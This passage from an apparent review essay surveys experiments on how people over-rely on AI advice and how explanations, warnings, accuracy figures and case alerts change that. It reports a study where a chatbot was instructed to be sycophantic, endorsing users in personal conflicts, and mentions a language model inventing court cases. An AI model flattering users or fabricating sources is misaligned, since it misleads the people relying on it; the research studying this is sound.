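|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| All of this, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly lower than alone |
| All of this, with confidence as well | 84% | Significantly lower than alone |
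| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Only the version showing selected quotations with search results significantly raised overall accuracy, to 73.3%. It helped when the assistant's verdict was right and did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped more when the verdict was right but lowered accuracy when it was wrong. For these effects to cancel out, the drop must have been roughly 20 points. Participants had read several warnings that the assistant's output could be misleading.

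According to Jain and colleagues, an earlier fact-checking study by Si and colleagues also found that showing people retrieved passages avoided over-reliance. Explanations that argued for both answers reduced over-reliance but made people reject more right answers. Jain and colleagues also cite a disinformation study by Schmitt and colleagues, in which written explanations made non-experts more accurate but led them to trust the AI blindly when it was wrong.

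Evidence is useful only if it is genuine and the person can judge what it shows. The DeepMind assistant's quotations were guaranteed to come from the web pages it named, but a language model can invent a source and present it as fluently as a real one. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a brief citing six court cases that a language model had made up. The citations made the brief look better supported, though anyone who tried to look them up would have found that the cases did not exist.

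The benefit of showing evidence did not last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of participants, who had more practice by then, people alone were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1%. On the sentences where the assistant was least confident, quotations no longer helped. People who saw the assistant's full output, including its verdict and confidence, did significantly worse than people alone. Because practice had helped participants get more sentences right on their own, there were more sentences on which the assistant could lead them to a wrong answer, as with the experienced doctors who diagnosed eardrums.

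The assistant was still useful when it decided some cases by itself. In the earlier round, the researchers let it judge the sentences it was confident about and used a majority vote of people who were shown quotations for the rest. This method was right on 91.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the people voting had no assistance. But several people judged each of the remaining sentences, which takes more work than asking one person. The method also depends on the AI having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, which may not hold on unfamiliar cases.

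### Why an explanation of an unfamiliar case can look normal

Most explanations describe the calculation that produced a recommendation. On an unfamiliar case, the model does the same calculation using patterns that may no longer hold, and the explanation can look as sensible as usual.

Suppose two patients have the same age, pulse and blood pressure, but only one takes beta-blockers, and the model has no record of the drug. The model receives the same numbers for both patients, so its rating must be the same, and so must any explanation calculated from the model and those numbers, perhaps "low risk because the pulse is steady". This explanation correctly describes how the model reached both ratings, but a steady pulse is weaker evidence of safety for the patient on beta-blockers.

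A nurse who already knows about the beta-blockers could still benefit from the explanation, because it shows that the rating depends on the pulse. Showing people which features the algorithm used had a similar benefit in the demand-forecasting experiment by Balakrishnan and colleagues. But the nurse has to know about the beta-blockers and realise that they matter, because the explanation includes neither fact.

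An explanation can reveal an error when it points to something obviously irrelevant. Fok and Weld give the example of an AI that diagnoses lung cancer and highlights a mark outside the lung. But in separate experiments, Jabbour, Morey, Liu and their colleagues found that image-based explanations, annotations and interactive explanations, respectively, did little to protect people from wrong predictions.

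Experts may find it easier to spot a flaw when they can inspect the whole model instead of one recommendation. Bansal and colleagues describe a model in which a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. Medical experts who saw the model's general rules suspected that this one was spurious. A hospital could correct such a rule before using the model, instead of relying on a nurse to notice it during a busy shift.

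### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see an AI's recommendation first may treat it as a starting point and adjust too little, a tendency called *anchoring*. Requiring them to record their own answer before they see the recommendation should reduce anchoring. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested this kind of procedure, known as *cognitive forcing*, on people who estimated the nutritional content of food from photographs. Making people wait before the AI's explanation appears is another way to force more thought.

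These procedures reduced over-reliance compared with showing explanations alone, according to the summary by Vasconcelos and colleagues. But participants also accepted fewer correct recommendations, and they performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least. A hospital that chose the procedure its nurses preferred could therefore end up with worse decisions.

A procedure that makes people less willing to accept any advice also reduces the gains on familiar cases. If deciding first halved the 60% switching rate in the worked example, whether the AI was right or wrong, the team's accuracy would drop from 83% to 81.5% with one unfamiliar case in ten. Advice would still start to do harm when more than 20% of cases were unfamiliar, because the gains and losses would both be halved.

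Deciding first could do more if it made people better at telling right advice from wrong. A nurse who examines a patient before seeing a "low risk" rating has specific evidence to compare with it, and may look more carefully than if the rating had come first. But deciding first takes time, and it loses much of its value if busy nurses enter a quick guess just to see the rating.

### Independent judgments and a second person

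Berger, Analytis and colleagues compared AI advice with the *hybrid confirmation tree*, a method in which a person and an AI make independent judgments. If they disagree, a second person who does not see the AI's answer decides. Nobody has to decide whether to accept the AI's recommendation.

The tree was about 16 percentage points more accurate than a single unaided person when the AI was right, and about 17 points less accurate when the AI was wrong. The loss follows from the design, because when there are two possible answers and the AI is wrong, the tree reaches the right answer only if both people are right. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, both are right 64% of the time.

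If all errors are independent, the formula that Berger and colleagues give for the tree's accuracy simplifies to:

P(person right) × [P(person right) + 2 × P(AI right) × P(person wrong)]

If the two people are equally accurate, the tree beats one person alone whenever the AI is right more than half the time. In the worked example, the tree would be right on 92.8% of familiar cases and 76.8% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 86% and 56% for the person who received advice.

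The tree's accuracy on unfamiliar cases depends heavily on whether the second person tends to make the same mistakes as the AI. If the second person were right in 47% of the disagreements where the AI was wrong and 71% of those where it was right, as in the ten datasets, the tree would be right on about 60% of the unfamiliar cases in the example. With the switching rates Berger and colleagues estimated for people receiving advice, the team would be right on about 73%. The tree is therefore more promising where the AI fails on something people find easy, such as a drug that every nurse on the ward knows about, than where the case is hard for everyone.

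Explaining the advice usually did not close the gap between advice and the tree. The tree was more accurate in 11 of 16 comparisons with explained advice, about equal in two and worse in three. Those three were all from a task where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. People alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person's answer was little better than chance.

Berger and colleagues calculated these results by combining answers that people had already given in other experiments. A real second person would know that the first person and the AI had disagreed, and might look more carefully. The tree also requires a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task, so a nurse working alone at night could not use it.

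The tree's accuracy depends heavily on who the second person is. In the five datasets where the same people worked with and without advice, the researchers ranked them by their accuracy without it. When the first person was from the bottom third and the second from the top third, the tree was 17 points more accurate than giving the first person AI advice. When both were from the bottom third, it was about 1 point less accurate than advice. A hospital could have junior staff judge every case and reserve its most accurate clinicians for cases where the staff and the AI disagree, but those clinicians would never see a patient whom both the junior staff member and the AI had wrongly judged to be safe.

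## Experiments with general warnings and stated accuracy

A general warning takes almost no time, whereas a second opinion takes up another person's time and deciding first takes up the nurse's. The dashboard could show a notice that its ratings are sometimes wrong, or that 20% of them are wrong, similar to the notices on chatbots that they can make mistakes.

A nurse who reads the notice might trust every rating a little less. That would reduce both the harm on the ward where many patients take beta-blockers and the benefit on a ward full of familiar kinds of patients. Or the notice might prompt the nurse to check ratings against the patient's vital signs, and so reject more wrong ratings without rejecting more right ones.

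### Warnings in a simulated diagnosis task

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, ran three experiments with an invented disease. Participants looked at pictures of tissue samples made up of dark and light cells, and used the more common colour to decide whether the patient had the disease. They had to pass a practice round first.

Each participant who had the AI classified 60 samples with its recommendation on the screen, then another 25 after the researchers switched it off. The simulated AI was right on 50 of the 60 samples. All ten errors were on samples in which the two colours were split 60 to 40 in a particular direction. A deterioration model might fail in the same consistent way with patients who take a certain drug.

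In the first experiment, 64 students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, 52 read that 80% were correct, and 59 read nothing about its accuracy. In the second, 100 people recruited online read that AI can reduce human error but is not infallible and can make biased or wrong recommendations. Another 98 read only that it can reduce human error. The third experiment repeated this comparison with 81 and 84 people, and added 78 who read the warning but worked without the AI throughout.

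The table shows how often participants misclassified the kind of sample that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages across two versions of the task.

| | Errors during the first 60 samples | Errors during the last 25, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no accuracy information | 29% | 19% |
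| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: never had the AI | 4% | 6% |

In the first experiment, the "20% wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the uninformed group on the second half of the AI's wrong recommendations, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. The results therefore don't establish Vicente and Matute's conclusion that stating the error rate protects people better than stating the accuracy. Earlier studies disagree about whether the wording matters. Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that it affected how people used an automated aid, while Kim and Song found that people accepted less advice when they had any figure for the AI's performance, regardless of wording.

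The general warning seemed to work well in the second experiment, but in the third the same warning made little difference, and that difference could be due to chance. Averaged over both experiments, people misclassified about 24% of these samples with the warning and 32% without it. People who worked alone misclassified only 4%, so the warning removed less than a third of the errors that AI assistance added.

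The AI also made people less accurate overall. In the third experiment, people working alone were right on about 97% of the 60 samples, and people with the AI were right on about 94%, whether or not they had read the warning. The AI's correct advice helped on one kind of sample, where people alone were wrong 13% of the time and people with the AI 3% to 5%, but its wrong advice caused more errors than its correct advice prevented.

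Most participants knew that the AI made mistakes, but they still had to recognise which of its recommendations were wrong. In the third experiment, more than four in five of those with the AI said they had noticed errors, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 17%. In the first experiment, the uninformed group estimated the error rate most accurately but still followed wrong advice the most.

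People also kept making the AI's mistake after they no longer had its help, as they had in an earlier study with the same task, *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*. In the last part of the third experiment, the warned group did not differ significantly from people who had never had the AI, or from the unwarned group. Vicente and Matute argue from the first comparison that the warning protects people from continuing to make the mistake, but the second experiment gives better support for some protection.

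The warnings did no visible harm in this task, as people accepted correct advice about as often with them as without them. However, the task was so easy that anyone who rejected a correct recommendation could usually reach the same answer alone. On a harder task, a warning that made people doubt good advice could reduce their accuracy. Gaba and colleagues, whom Vicente and Matute cite, found that people were less likely to trust a fair model when it came with an explicit warning about bias.

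### Telling people how accurate the AI is

A stated accuracy should matter most when people expect too much of an AI. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues, 2024) tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television game show from the 1950s. Three contestants claimed to be the same person, and two were lying. Each of 545 participants read five transcripts and guessed who was telling the truth. They then saw an AI's guess for each transcript and could keep their own answer or switch. About half first learned how many of the five the AI had got right.

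The AI used GPT-4 and was right on 56% of 132 transcripts. To create advisers of different accuracy, the researchers drew sets of five transcripts in which the AI had guessed one, two or three correctly.

| AI's accuracy | Participants knew it | First guesses right | Final answers right | Switched to the AI's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 31% | 26% | 22% |
| 20% | Yes | 25% | 25% | 14% |
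| 40% | No | 40% | 38% | 24% |
| 40% | Yes | 42% | 44% | 17% |
| 60% | No | 38% | 48% | 25% |
| 60% | Yes | 36% | 46% | 23% |

Participants who did not know that the worst adviser was right only 20% of the time were 5 percentage points less accurate with its advice than alone. Those who knew lost no accuracy. With the best adviser, people gained about 10 points whether or not they knew how accurate it was.

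The participants' expectations explain this pattern. Those who weren't told the AI's accuracy expected it, on average, to be right on about three of the five transcripts, whichever adviser they had. This was correct for the best adviser, so seeing its true accuracy gave people little reason to change their behaviour. It was far too optimistic for the worst adviser, and people who saw that adviser's true accuracy switched about a third less often. Some still switched, even though the adviser was right only 20% of the time, which is worse than choosing at random among the three contestants.

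The benefit to accuracy is less certain than it looks. With the worst adviser, informed and uninformed participants ended with almost the same accuracy, 25% and 26%. The informed group's accuracy didn't fall, partly because it had started about 6 points lower, with fewer right answers to lose. That initial gap was due to chance, since nobody had received any information yet. The drop in switching is better evidence that disclosure changed people's behaviour.

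The experiment varied the difficulty of the transcripts along with the quality of the advice, which affects what the results mean. All three advisers were the same AI, but for the worst one the researchers chose transcripts that the AI had mostly got wrong. People also found those transcripts harder, getting 28% right by themselves compared with 41% and 37% for the other two sets.

The worst adviser resembles an AI after a distribution shift, in that its average accuracy was respectable but it was failing on the cases its users saw. But participants learned its accuracy on those exact five transcripts, whereas a hospital would not know an AI's accuracy on its next five patients, only its accuracy in earlier tests. If participants had read that the AI was right 56% of the time, they would have expected almost the same accuracy as the uninformed group did, and would probably have lost accuracy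 in the same way. Stating an AI's accuracy can correct a general overestimate of AI, but on unfamiliar cases it may lead people to trust advice they should doubt.

### An instruction to be sceptical

*Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) tested whether people make better decisions when urged to distrust an AI. In four small experiments, 131 people sorted 216 images alone, then returned on another day to sort the same material with advice from a simulated AI. Some sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated.

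The experiment compared a strong warning with a mild one. All participants learned that the AI was good at the task but could make mistakes. One group also read that some of these mistakes would be obvious to a person, that intuition was a useful guide to the rest, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

| | Strong warning | Mild warning |
|---|---|---|
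| Accepted right advice | 85.1% | 85.9% |
| Accepted wrong advice | 44.2% | 46.0% |
| Switched to right advice after a different first answer | 74.4% | 74.0% |
| Switched to wrong advice after a different first answer | 34.3% | 34.8% |

The strong warning made almost no difference to accuracy, with both groups right on about 79% of images. A finer analysis, which accounted for how well each person had done alone, found that people with the strong warning gained slightly less from right advice. Any reduction in the harm from wrong advice was too small to establish. Peters and Scharlau conclude that the instruction reduced over-reliance slightly at most and increased under-reliance. Only one of the four experiments suggested a benefit.

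The last two rows of the table correspond to the two rates in the switching formula. Participants switched to right advice about twice as often as to wrong advice, so they could partly tell the two apart, but the strong warning did not improve this ability. Alone, they were right on about 66% of images, compared with about 80% for the AI, so they had a lot to gain from its advice. When the advice was wrong, their accuracy fell from about 67% to 55%. These figures include some changes that would have happened without any advice, because people often give a different answer when they see a difficult image again, and some participants had practised in between.

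The AI's accuracy started at about 90%, fell in steps to 75%, 60% and 45%, then returned to 90%. Participants noticed the decline, reporting less trust and more distrust once accuracy had fallen below 75%. Their trust did not recover when the AI's accuracy did, but they then did as well with its advice as they had before the decline. TRR 318, the research programme at Paderborn University that includes the study, reports both the lasting loss of trust and Peters's surprise that the call for scepticism did not help. A hospital would learn little about how often its nurses followed the AI's wrong advice by asking how much they trusted it.

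The participants read the warning only at the start and may have stopped thinking about it. Peters and Scharlau mention a study by Bo and colleagues in which a notice that stayed on the screen reduced over-reliance on a language model. Metzger and colleagues showed people a notice only before they used a chatbot, and it did not change what they thought of the chatbot's answers.

### Warnings about sycophancy

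A warning can fail even when it stays on the screen. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot, a version of GPT-4o, to treat whatever the person had done as reasonable and justified. Earlier experiments had found that people become less willing to repair a conflict after talking to a sycophantic chatbot than after talking to a non-sycophantic one.

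One group saw no label, while the others saw a banner above the chat throughout the conversation. The mildest banner said only that the chatbot was an AI. The second added that it might agree with users even when they were wrong, and the third also warned that such agreement can harm people's relationships and well-being.

The first banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The other two lowered people's trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, and people rated it as less objective. But people who saw these banners were still about as convinced that they had been in the right, and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

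The contrast is less sharp than the paper's title suggests. People who saw either of the two stronger banners were slightly less convinced that they were right, by 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations. This could be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a reduction of about 0.2, more than the 0.15 the researchers had chosen beforehand as the smallest effect of interest. The banners' effect on trust was also small. The banners probably changed people's opinion of the chatbot a little and their view of the conflict less, if at all.

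The experiment also can't show whether the warnings made anyone more accurate, because these conflicts had no agreed right answer. It is still relevant to cases where an AI confirms a user's mistake, as AI teammates sometimes did for the trivia players. A notice telling users to check doubtful advice helps little when the advice seems obviously right.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons the banners had so little effect. People felt just as understood and cared for by the chatbot with the banners as without them, and those feelings may be what persuades them. They may also accept that flattery sways other people but doubt that it sways them. A warning could even make people wrongly believe they understand how the system works, which can lead them to rely on it more.

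In the studies these researchers cite, teaching people about AI has had mixed success at best. Puppart and Aru found that a short lesson in AI literacy did not reduce over-reliance on wrong recommendations from ChatGPT. In an experiment by Marvel and Ju, warning labels did not stop sycophantic AI from making people overconfident in political discussions.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require both kinds of information for high-risk AI systems. Article 13 covers what users must be told, including the system's accuracy. Article 14 covers human oversight, which Vicente and Matute summarise as requiring that the person in charge be able to understand the system's strengths and limits, interpret its output correctly, override it, and remain aware of the human tendency to over-rely on it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*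 (2026), an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system.

The experiments give little reason to expect that awareness alone will make human oversight effective. Most of the warned participants in Vicente and Matute's third experiment noticed the AI's mistakes, but the warned group as a whole still followed about a third of those mistakes. Vicente and Matute also point out that current legislation does not define adequate supervision, so a hospital could inform its nurses properly and still not know whether they were catching the AI's errors.

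An overall accuracy figure also doesn't show how the errors are distributed. The AI in those experiments was right on every sample of five kinds and wrong on every sample of the sixth, so its overall accuracy was 83%. An AI that made the same number of errors at random would have the same accuracy, but its users would have to check all of its advice. Participants who knew which kind of sample the AI got wrong could have ignored its advice on those samples and followed it on the rest.

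## Experiments with alerts about the particular case

A case alert would mark the particular ratings the nurse should doubt. To produce one, software has to estimate how reliable the AI's rating of a patient is before anyone knows the patient's outcome. Developers have several ways to estimate this, but all of them miss some errors.

### How software produces an alert

The simplest method is a *range check*. Software stores the lowest and highest value of each feature in the training data and flags any new case with a value outside those limits. Liu and colleagues trained their AI on defendants aged 25 or over, so a range check would have flagged every younger defendant.

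A range check can't detect an unusual combination of ordinary values. An apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms passes if the training data include some apartments with one bedroom and others with three bathrooms. Tighter limits catch more unusual cases, but false alarms accumulate across measurements. If a dashboard checks 20 unrelated measurements and flags the most extreme 1% of values for each, about 18% of ordinary patients will have at least one flag.

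Software can instead treat each case as a point, with one coordinate for each feature, and flag points that are far from the training data as a whole. This method flags the apartment with three bathrooms, because most apartments with that many bathrooms have more bedrooms. For images and text, software first converts each input into a long list of numbers called an *embedding*. Similar inputs should have embeddings that are close together.

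Distance can identify an unfamiliar case only if the coordinates capture what makes it unfamiliar. In the experiment by Li and colleagues, distance barely separated dogs from the familiar classes. It also can't identify the patients on beta-blockers if the model has no record of the drug.

Low confidence can also trigger an alert. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes how common models calculate confidence. A decision tree uses a series of tests on a new case's features to place it in a group of training cases. Its confidence is the share of that group with the predicted outcome. A random forest averages this figure over many trees. A neural network usually converts its final outputs into positive numbers, one for each possible answer, that add up to 1.

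None of these calculations checks whether the case belongs with the training data. A tree puts every case into some group, even one that resembles nothing in the group. A network must divide all its confidence among the answers it was trained to give, even when none of them is right. Some developers therefore generate artificial unfamiliar examples and train the model to assign low confidence to them, but this complicates training, and the artificial examples may not resemble the unfamiliar cases the model later receives.

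Behzad and colleagues instead trained a second model, a single decision tree, to predict the first one's mistakes. The first model was a random forest that predicted whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year, and it was right on 80% of new cases. The best version of the tree was right 66% of the time about whether the forest had made a mistake. If the tree was equally accurate on the forest's right and wrong answers, it would flag about 404 of every 1,000 predictions, and only about a third of those would be wrong.

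The tree may have done poorly because it learned from the forest's mistakes on the forest's own training data. The forest was trained with the right answers to those cases and was wrong on them only half as often as on new ones, so its mistakes may have been of a different kind. A model like this also can't learn about a type of patient missing from the records.

### How often the alerts would be right

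Even a fairly good detector produces many false alerts when unfamiliar cases are rare. Suppose 50 of a hospital's 1,000 patients are unfamiliar to the AI. A detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other patients produces 40 correct alerts and 95 false ones.

| | Alert | No alert |
|---|---|---|
| 50 unfamiliar patients | 40 | 10 |
| 950 familiar patients | 95 | 855 |
| All patients | 135 | 865 |

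Only 40 of the 135 alerts (30%) are for unfamiliar patients, and another 10 unfamiliar patients have no alert. With the same detector, the share of correct alerts would fall to about 4% if only 5 patients in 1,000 were unfamiliar, and rise to 89% if a distribution shift made half of the patients unfamiliar. A nurse used to false alerts may therefore keep dismissing alerts after a shift, when most of them are correct. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, warn that people can begin to ignore alerts that appear constantly.

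Most of the AI's mistakes would also come without an alert. In the worked example, the AI is wrong on 60% of unfamiliar cases and 10% of familiar ones, which makes 30 wrong ratings for unfamiliar patients and 95 for familiar ones. If, within each group, the detector is equally likely to flag right and wrong ratings, it flags 24 of the 30 and about 10 of the 95, leaving about 73% of the AI's errors without an alert.

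These alerts would still do some good. Suppose the person switches to the AI's answer in 60% of disagreements when there is no alert and in 10% when there is one. The person gets 8 more decisions right on the 40 unfamiliar patients with alerts, and about 5 fewer right on the 95 familiar patients with false alerts. On all 50 unfamiliar patients, accuracy rises from 56% to 72%, which removes two thirds of the loss relative to the 80% the person achieves alone. But total correct decisions rise only from 845 to 848, so a hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would hardly see the improvement.

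If the detector wrongly flagged more than about 17% of familiar patients, the alerts would lower overall accuracy. The nurse could avoid this by examining each flagged patient instead of rejecting the rating, but would have to examine 135 patients to reach 40 unfamiliar ones.

### Warnings for outliers and endorsements for ordinary cases

In practice, people may not change their behaviour as neatly as the person in this example. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira, Balakrishnan and Tong, studied how people adjust an AI's predictions when some cases are outliers that aren't representative of its training data. Ideally, people would make larger adjustments on outliers, where the AI has to extrapolate.

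The researchers expected people to adjust the AI's predictions too similarly across cases, which they call *naïve adjusting behavior*. Suppose an AI's predictions are 10 units too high on ordinary cases and 50 units too high on outliers. A person who sees both kinds and subtracts 30 every time is 20 units off on every case. Someone who saw only ordinary cases, or only outliers, could find the right adjustment and keep using it. Three of the four researchers had found a similar habit, naive advice weighting, in the experiments on demand forecasts.

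In the first experiment, participants who faced a mixture of ordinary cases and outliers, as nurses nearly always do, ended up 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than participants who faced only one kind.

The researchers then designed two notices, a *warning* that a case's feature values were outliers and an *endorsement* that they were typical of the training data. In the second experiment, warnings reduced people's distance from the best prediction by an average of 35%, endorsements by 28%, and both together by 49%. If participants started from the same point as in the first experiment, those who saw both notices would still have been roughly 24% to 41% further from the best prediction than people who faced only one kind of case.

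A third experiment included cases with values only slightly outside the range of the training data, and the notices still helped. Such cases are difficult for range checks, which treat a value just beyond the limit the same as one far beyond it, even though the AI may be almost as accurate on these borderline cases as on familiar ones.

These percentages only compare people who had the AI's predictions, so they can't show whether the notices made people more accurate than they would have been alone. The notices were also easy to get right, because the researchers defined an outlier by its feature values, which software can check. Endorsements would be riskier with an imperfect detector. In the hospital with 1,000 patients, the 865 without an alert would receive an endorsement, including the 10 unfamiliar patients the detector missed. More than one in ten of the endorsed ratings would be wrong.

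### Apartments with too many bathrooms

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* tested an alert and an explanation on the same task, and some of its experiments included people without an AI. Participants estimated the sale prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. The AI was a simple model that predicted the price by adding or subtracting an amount for each feature of the apartment. It used either two features (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight. Everyone who had the model saw the same predictions, but only some also saw the weight of each feature.

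In the first experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues randomly assigned 1,250 people to these four versions or to a group without the model. Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real price of each. They then priced ten ordinary apartments, followed by two unusual one-bedroom apartments. One was a real apartment with two bathrooms, and the researchers invented the other, which had three. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its predictions for both were much too high.

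People with the model were more accurate than people alone on ordinary apartments, though less accurate than the model itself. On the real apartment with two bathrooms, an unusual case, people with the model made larger errors than people alone. The results were similar when 750 new participants saw the same apartments at a tenth of the price, closer to typical US prices.

Showing people how the model worked did not protect them from its errors. People who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it. But on ordinary apartments, they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the predictions of the eight-feature model, although following the predictions would have made their own estimates more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the workings of either model corrected the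 model's inflated price less than people who saw only the prediction. On the apartment with two bathrooms, people who saw the workings made larger errors but did not stay significantly closer to the model's prediction.

This is surprising because the flaw was visible on the screen. Anyone who looked at the weight for bathrooms could have asked whether a second or third bathroom is worth $350,000 in a one-bedroom apartment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that people had so much to read that they did not notice the odd layout. Consistent with this, people who saw the workings of the eight-feature model also made the largest errors on ordinary apartments.

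The researchers tested this idea in their fourth experiment by adding text that flagged apartments with peculiar layouts as outliers. Without the text, people who saw the model's workings again corrected its mistakes less than people who saw only its predictions. With the text, this difference essentially disappeared.

The alert therefore removed the extra harm that came from showing people the model's workings. Everyone in that comparison had the model, so it doesn't show whether an alert can make people as accurate on unusual apartments as they would be without the model. The alert also had two advantages that a hospital's might lack. The researchers knew which apartments were unusual, and an ordinary person who notices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms can guess whether the model's estimate will be too high or too low.

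Another experiment in the series supports the idea that people have to notice the oddity first. About 1,000 people priced all the apartments before learning that they would see a model's predictions. Those who then saw the model's workings corrected its mistakes better than people in the first two experiments had. The researchers suggest that pricing an apartment without the model draws people's attention to its layout before the model's details distract them.

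### Notices about the AI's weak spots

An AI can also be unreliable on a recognisable group of cases that are not outliers. Cabrera and colleagues tested notices that gave the AI's accuracy on such groups. They assigned each of 225 people one of three tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. For each task, some participants had no AI, some had a simulated AI, and some had the same AI with notices.

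Each participant judged 30 cases. The AI was right on 19 of 20 ordinary cases, but on only 2 of 5 cases from one weak group and 1 of 5 from another. The weak groups of reviews were those with fewer than 50 words and those with more than three exclamation marks. The weak groups of birds were two kinds of wren and two kinds of woodpecker. Participants with notices saw one on each of the ten cases from the weak groups. Everyone with the AI had read that it was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the cases they saw.

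People who saw the AI's answers with notices were significantly more accurate than people alone on the reviews (95% interval 6 to 22 points) and on the birds (0 to 16 points). People who saw the answers without notices were not significantly more accurate than people alone on either task. But the difference between people with and without notices was not significant in any of the tasks, so the experiment doesn't establish that the notices raised overall accuracy. With about 25 people per group, only a large effect would have been clear. On the satellite images, none of the three groups differed significantly. People alone were already right about 90% of the time, so they had little to gain from a much less accurate AI.

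The results for woodpeckers are the clearest evidence for case alerts. People who had the AI's answers but no alerts were significantly less accurate on woodpeckers than people alone. People who also got alerts did better than those who didn't, and their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of people alone, so the alerts apparently undid the harm from the AI's bad advice.

The notices didn't have this effect on the fake reviews. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that participants did not know what to do when they learned that the AI was probably wrong. People alone were right on only 56% of reviews, little better than guessing. A notice that the AI was right 20% of the time should still have been very useful, because a review is either genuine or fake, and reversing the AI's answer would have been right 80% of the time. Participants apparently didn't do this much. For the birds, by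 contrast, a notice could state which two species the AI confused, and a participant who could tell them apart only had to look again.

The nurse's situation is more like the woodpecker case when the alert names something the nurse can check, such as a drug on the patient's chart. If the nurse has no idea what the right rating is, an alert may only lead the nurse to replace a wrong answer with a guess.

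Cabrera and colleagues also conclude that notices about groups of cases where the AI does poorly made people rely on it more in cases without a notice. That would be sensible if the AI were right in those cases, as it nearly always was in this experiment. But the difference in accuracy on those cases between people with and without notices could be due to chance.

People may need practice to use such notices. On the reviews, the group with notices started at about the same accuracy as people who had the AI without notices. Its accuracy then rose by about 18 points between the first case and the last, by the researchers' fitted trend. The notices did not change how much people said they trusted the AI or how helpful they found it.

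These alerts were unusually good. They appeared on a third of all cases, and the AI was wrong on seven in ten of those cases. In the hospital with 135 alerts, the AI would be wrong on only a quarter of the flagged cases.

### Rules learned from people's mistakes

When researchers do not choose an AI's errors, they have to find where those errors occur. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated this search. They collected the answers people gave without the AI, the AI's answers, and a record of when people chose to use the AI. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar cases where people would do better if they always used the AI's answer or always ignored it. Each group is a neighbourhood in an embedding, and a new case belongs to it if it lies within a certain distance of the centre.

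People can't easily interpret a list of coordinates, so a language model wrote a description of each group. It compared examples inside the group with examples outside it, and revised the description when the algorithm found cases that did not fit. The final description for one group of road images was about driving at night on a clear, uncongested highway.

The researchers taught participants these rules in short lessons. In each lesson, a participant judged one example, learned whether they and the AI were right, and then read about the group the example belonged to and how accurate people and the AI were on that group. Some participants also saw on-screen advice to use or ignore the AI when a new case belonged to one of the groups. This advice serves as a case alert where the AI is unreliable and as an endorsement where it is reliable.

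Participants either looked for traffic lights in blurred road images, with help from an image model, or answered exam questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI and on-screen advice | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with the AI and lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
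| People with the AI, lessons and on-screen advice | 79.9% | 73.7% |

On the traffic lights, people who took the lessons were significantly more accurate than people who had the AI but no lessons. They were also 4.1 points more accurate than people alone, a difference that falls just short of the usual threshold for significance, judging by the published standard errors. On-screen advice produced no significant gain, with or without lessons. People who took the lessons used the button that accepted the AI's answer on 25.5% of images without the advice and 66.5% with it, but the advice made them no more accurate. It clearly influenced them, so it didn't fail because people ignored it.

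On the exam questions, the lessons made no difference. Participants who got on-screen advice without lessons were about 5 points less accurate, although chance could explain the difference, and took about 6 seconds longer per question. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that participants already had a useful signal. GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence reason for each answer, and sometimes wrote that the question did not contain enough information to answer, which also works as an alert about that question.

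Everyone in these experiments also read a summary of the AI's accuracy on different kinds of case. For the traffic lights, it gave the image model's accuracy as 86% on images with no lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 90% on images with more than five. These figures are hard to use, because a person who can tell how many traffic lights are in a blurred image has already finished the task. Similarly, in a hospital, an alert that the AI is unreliable on patients with early sepsis would not help a nurse who is trying to find out which patients have it.

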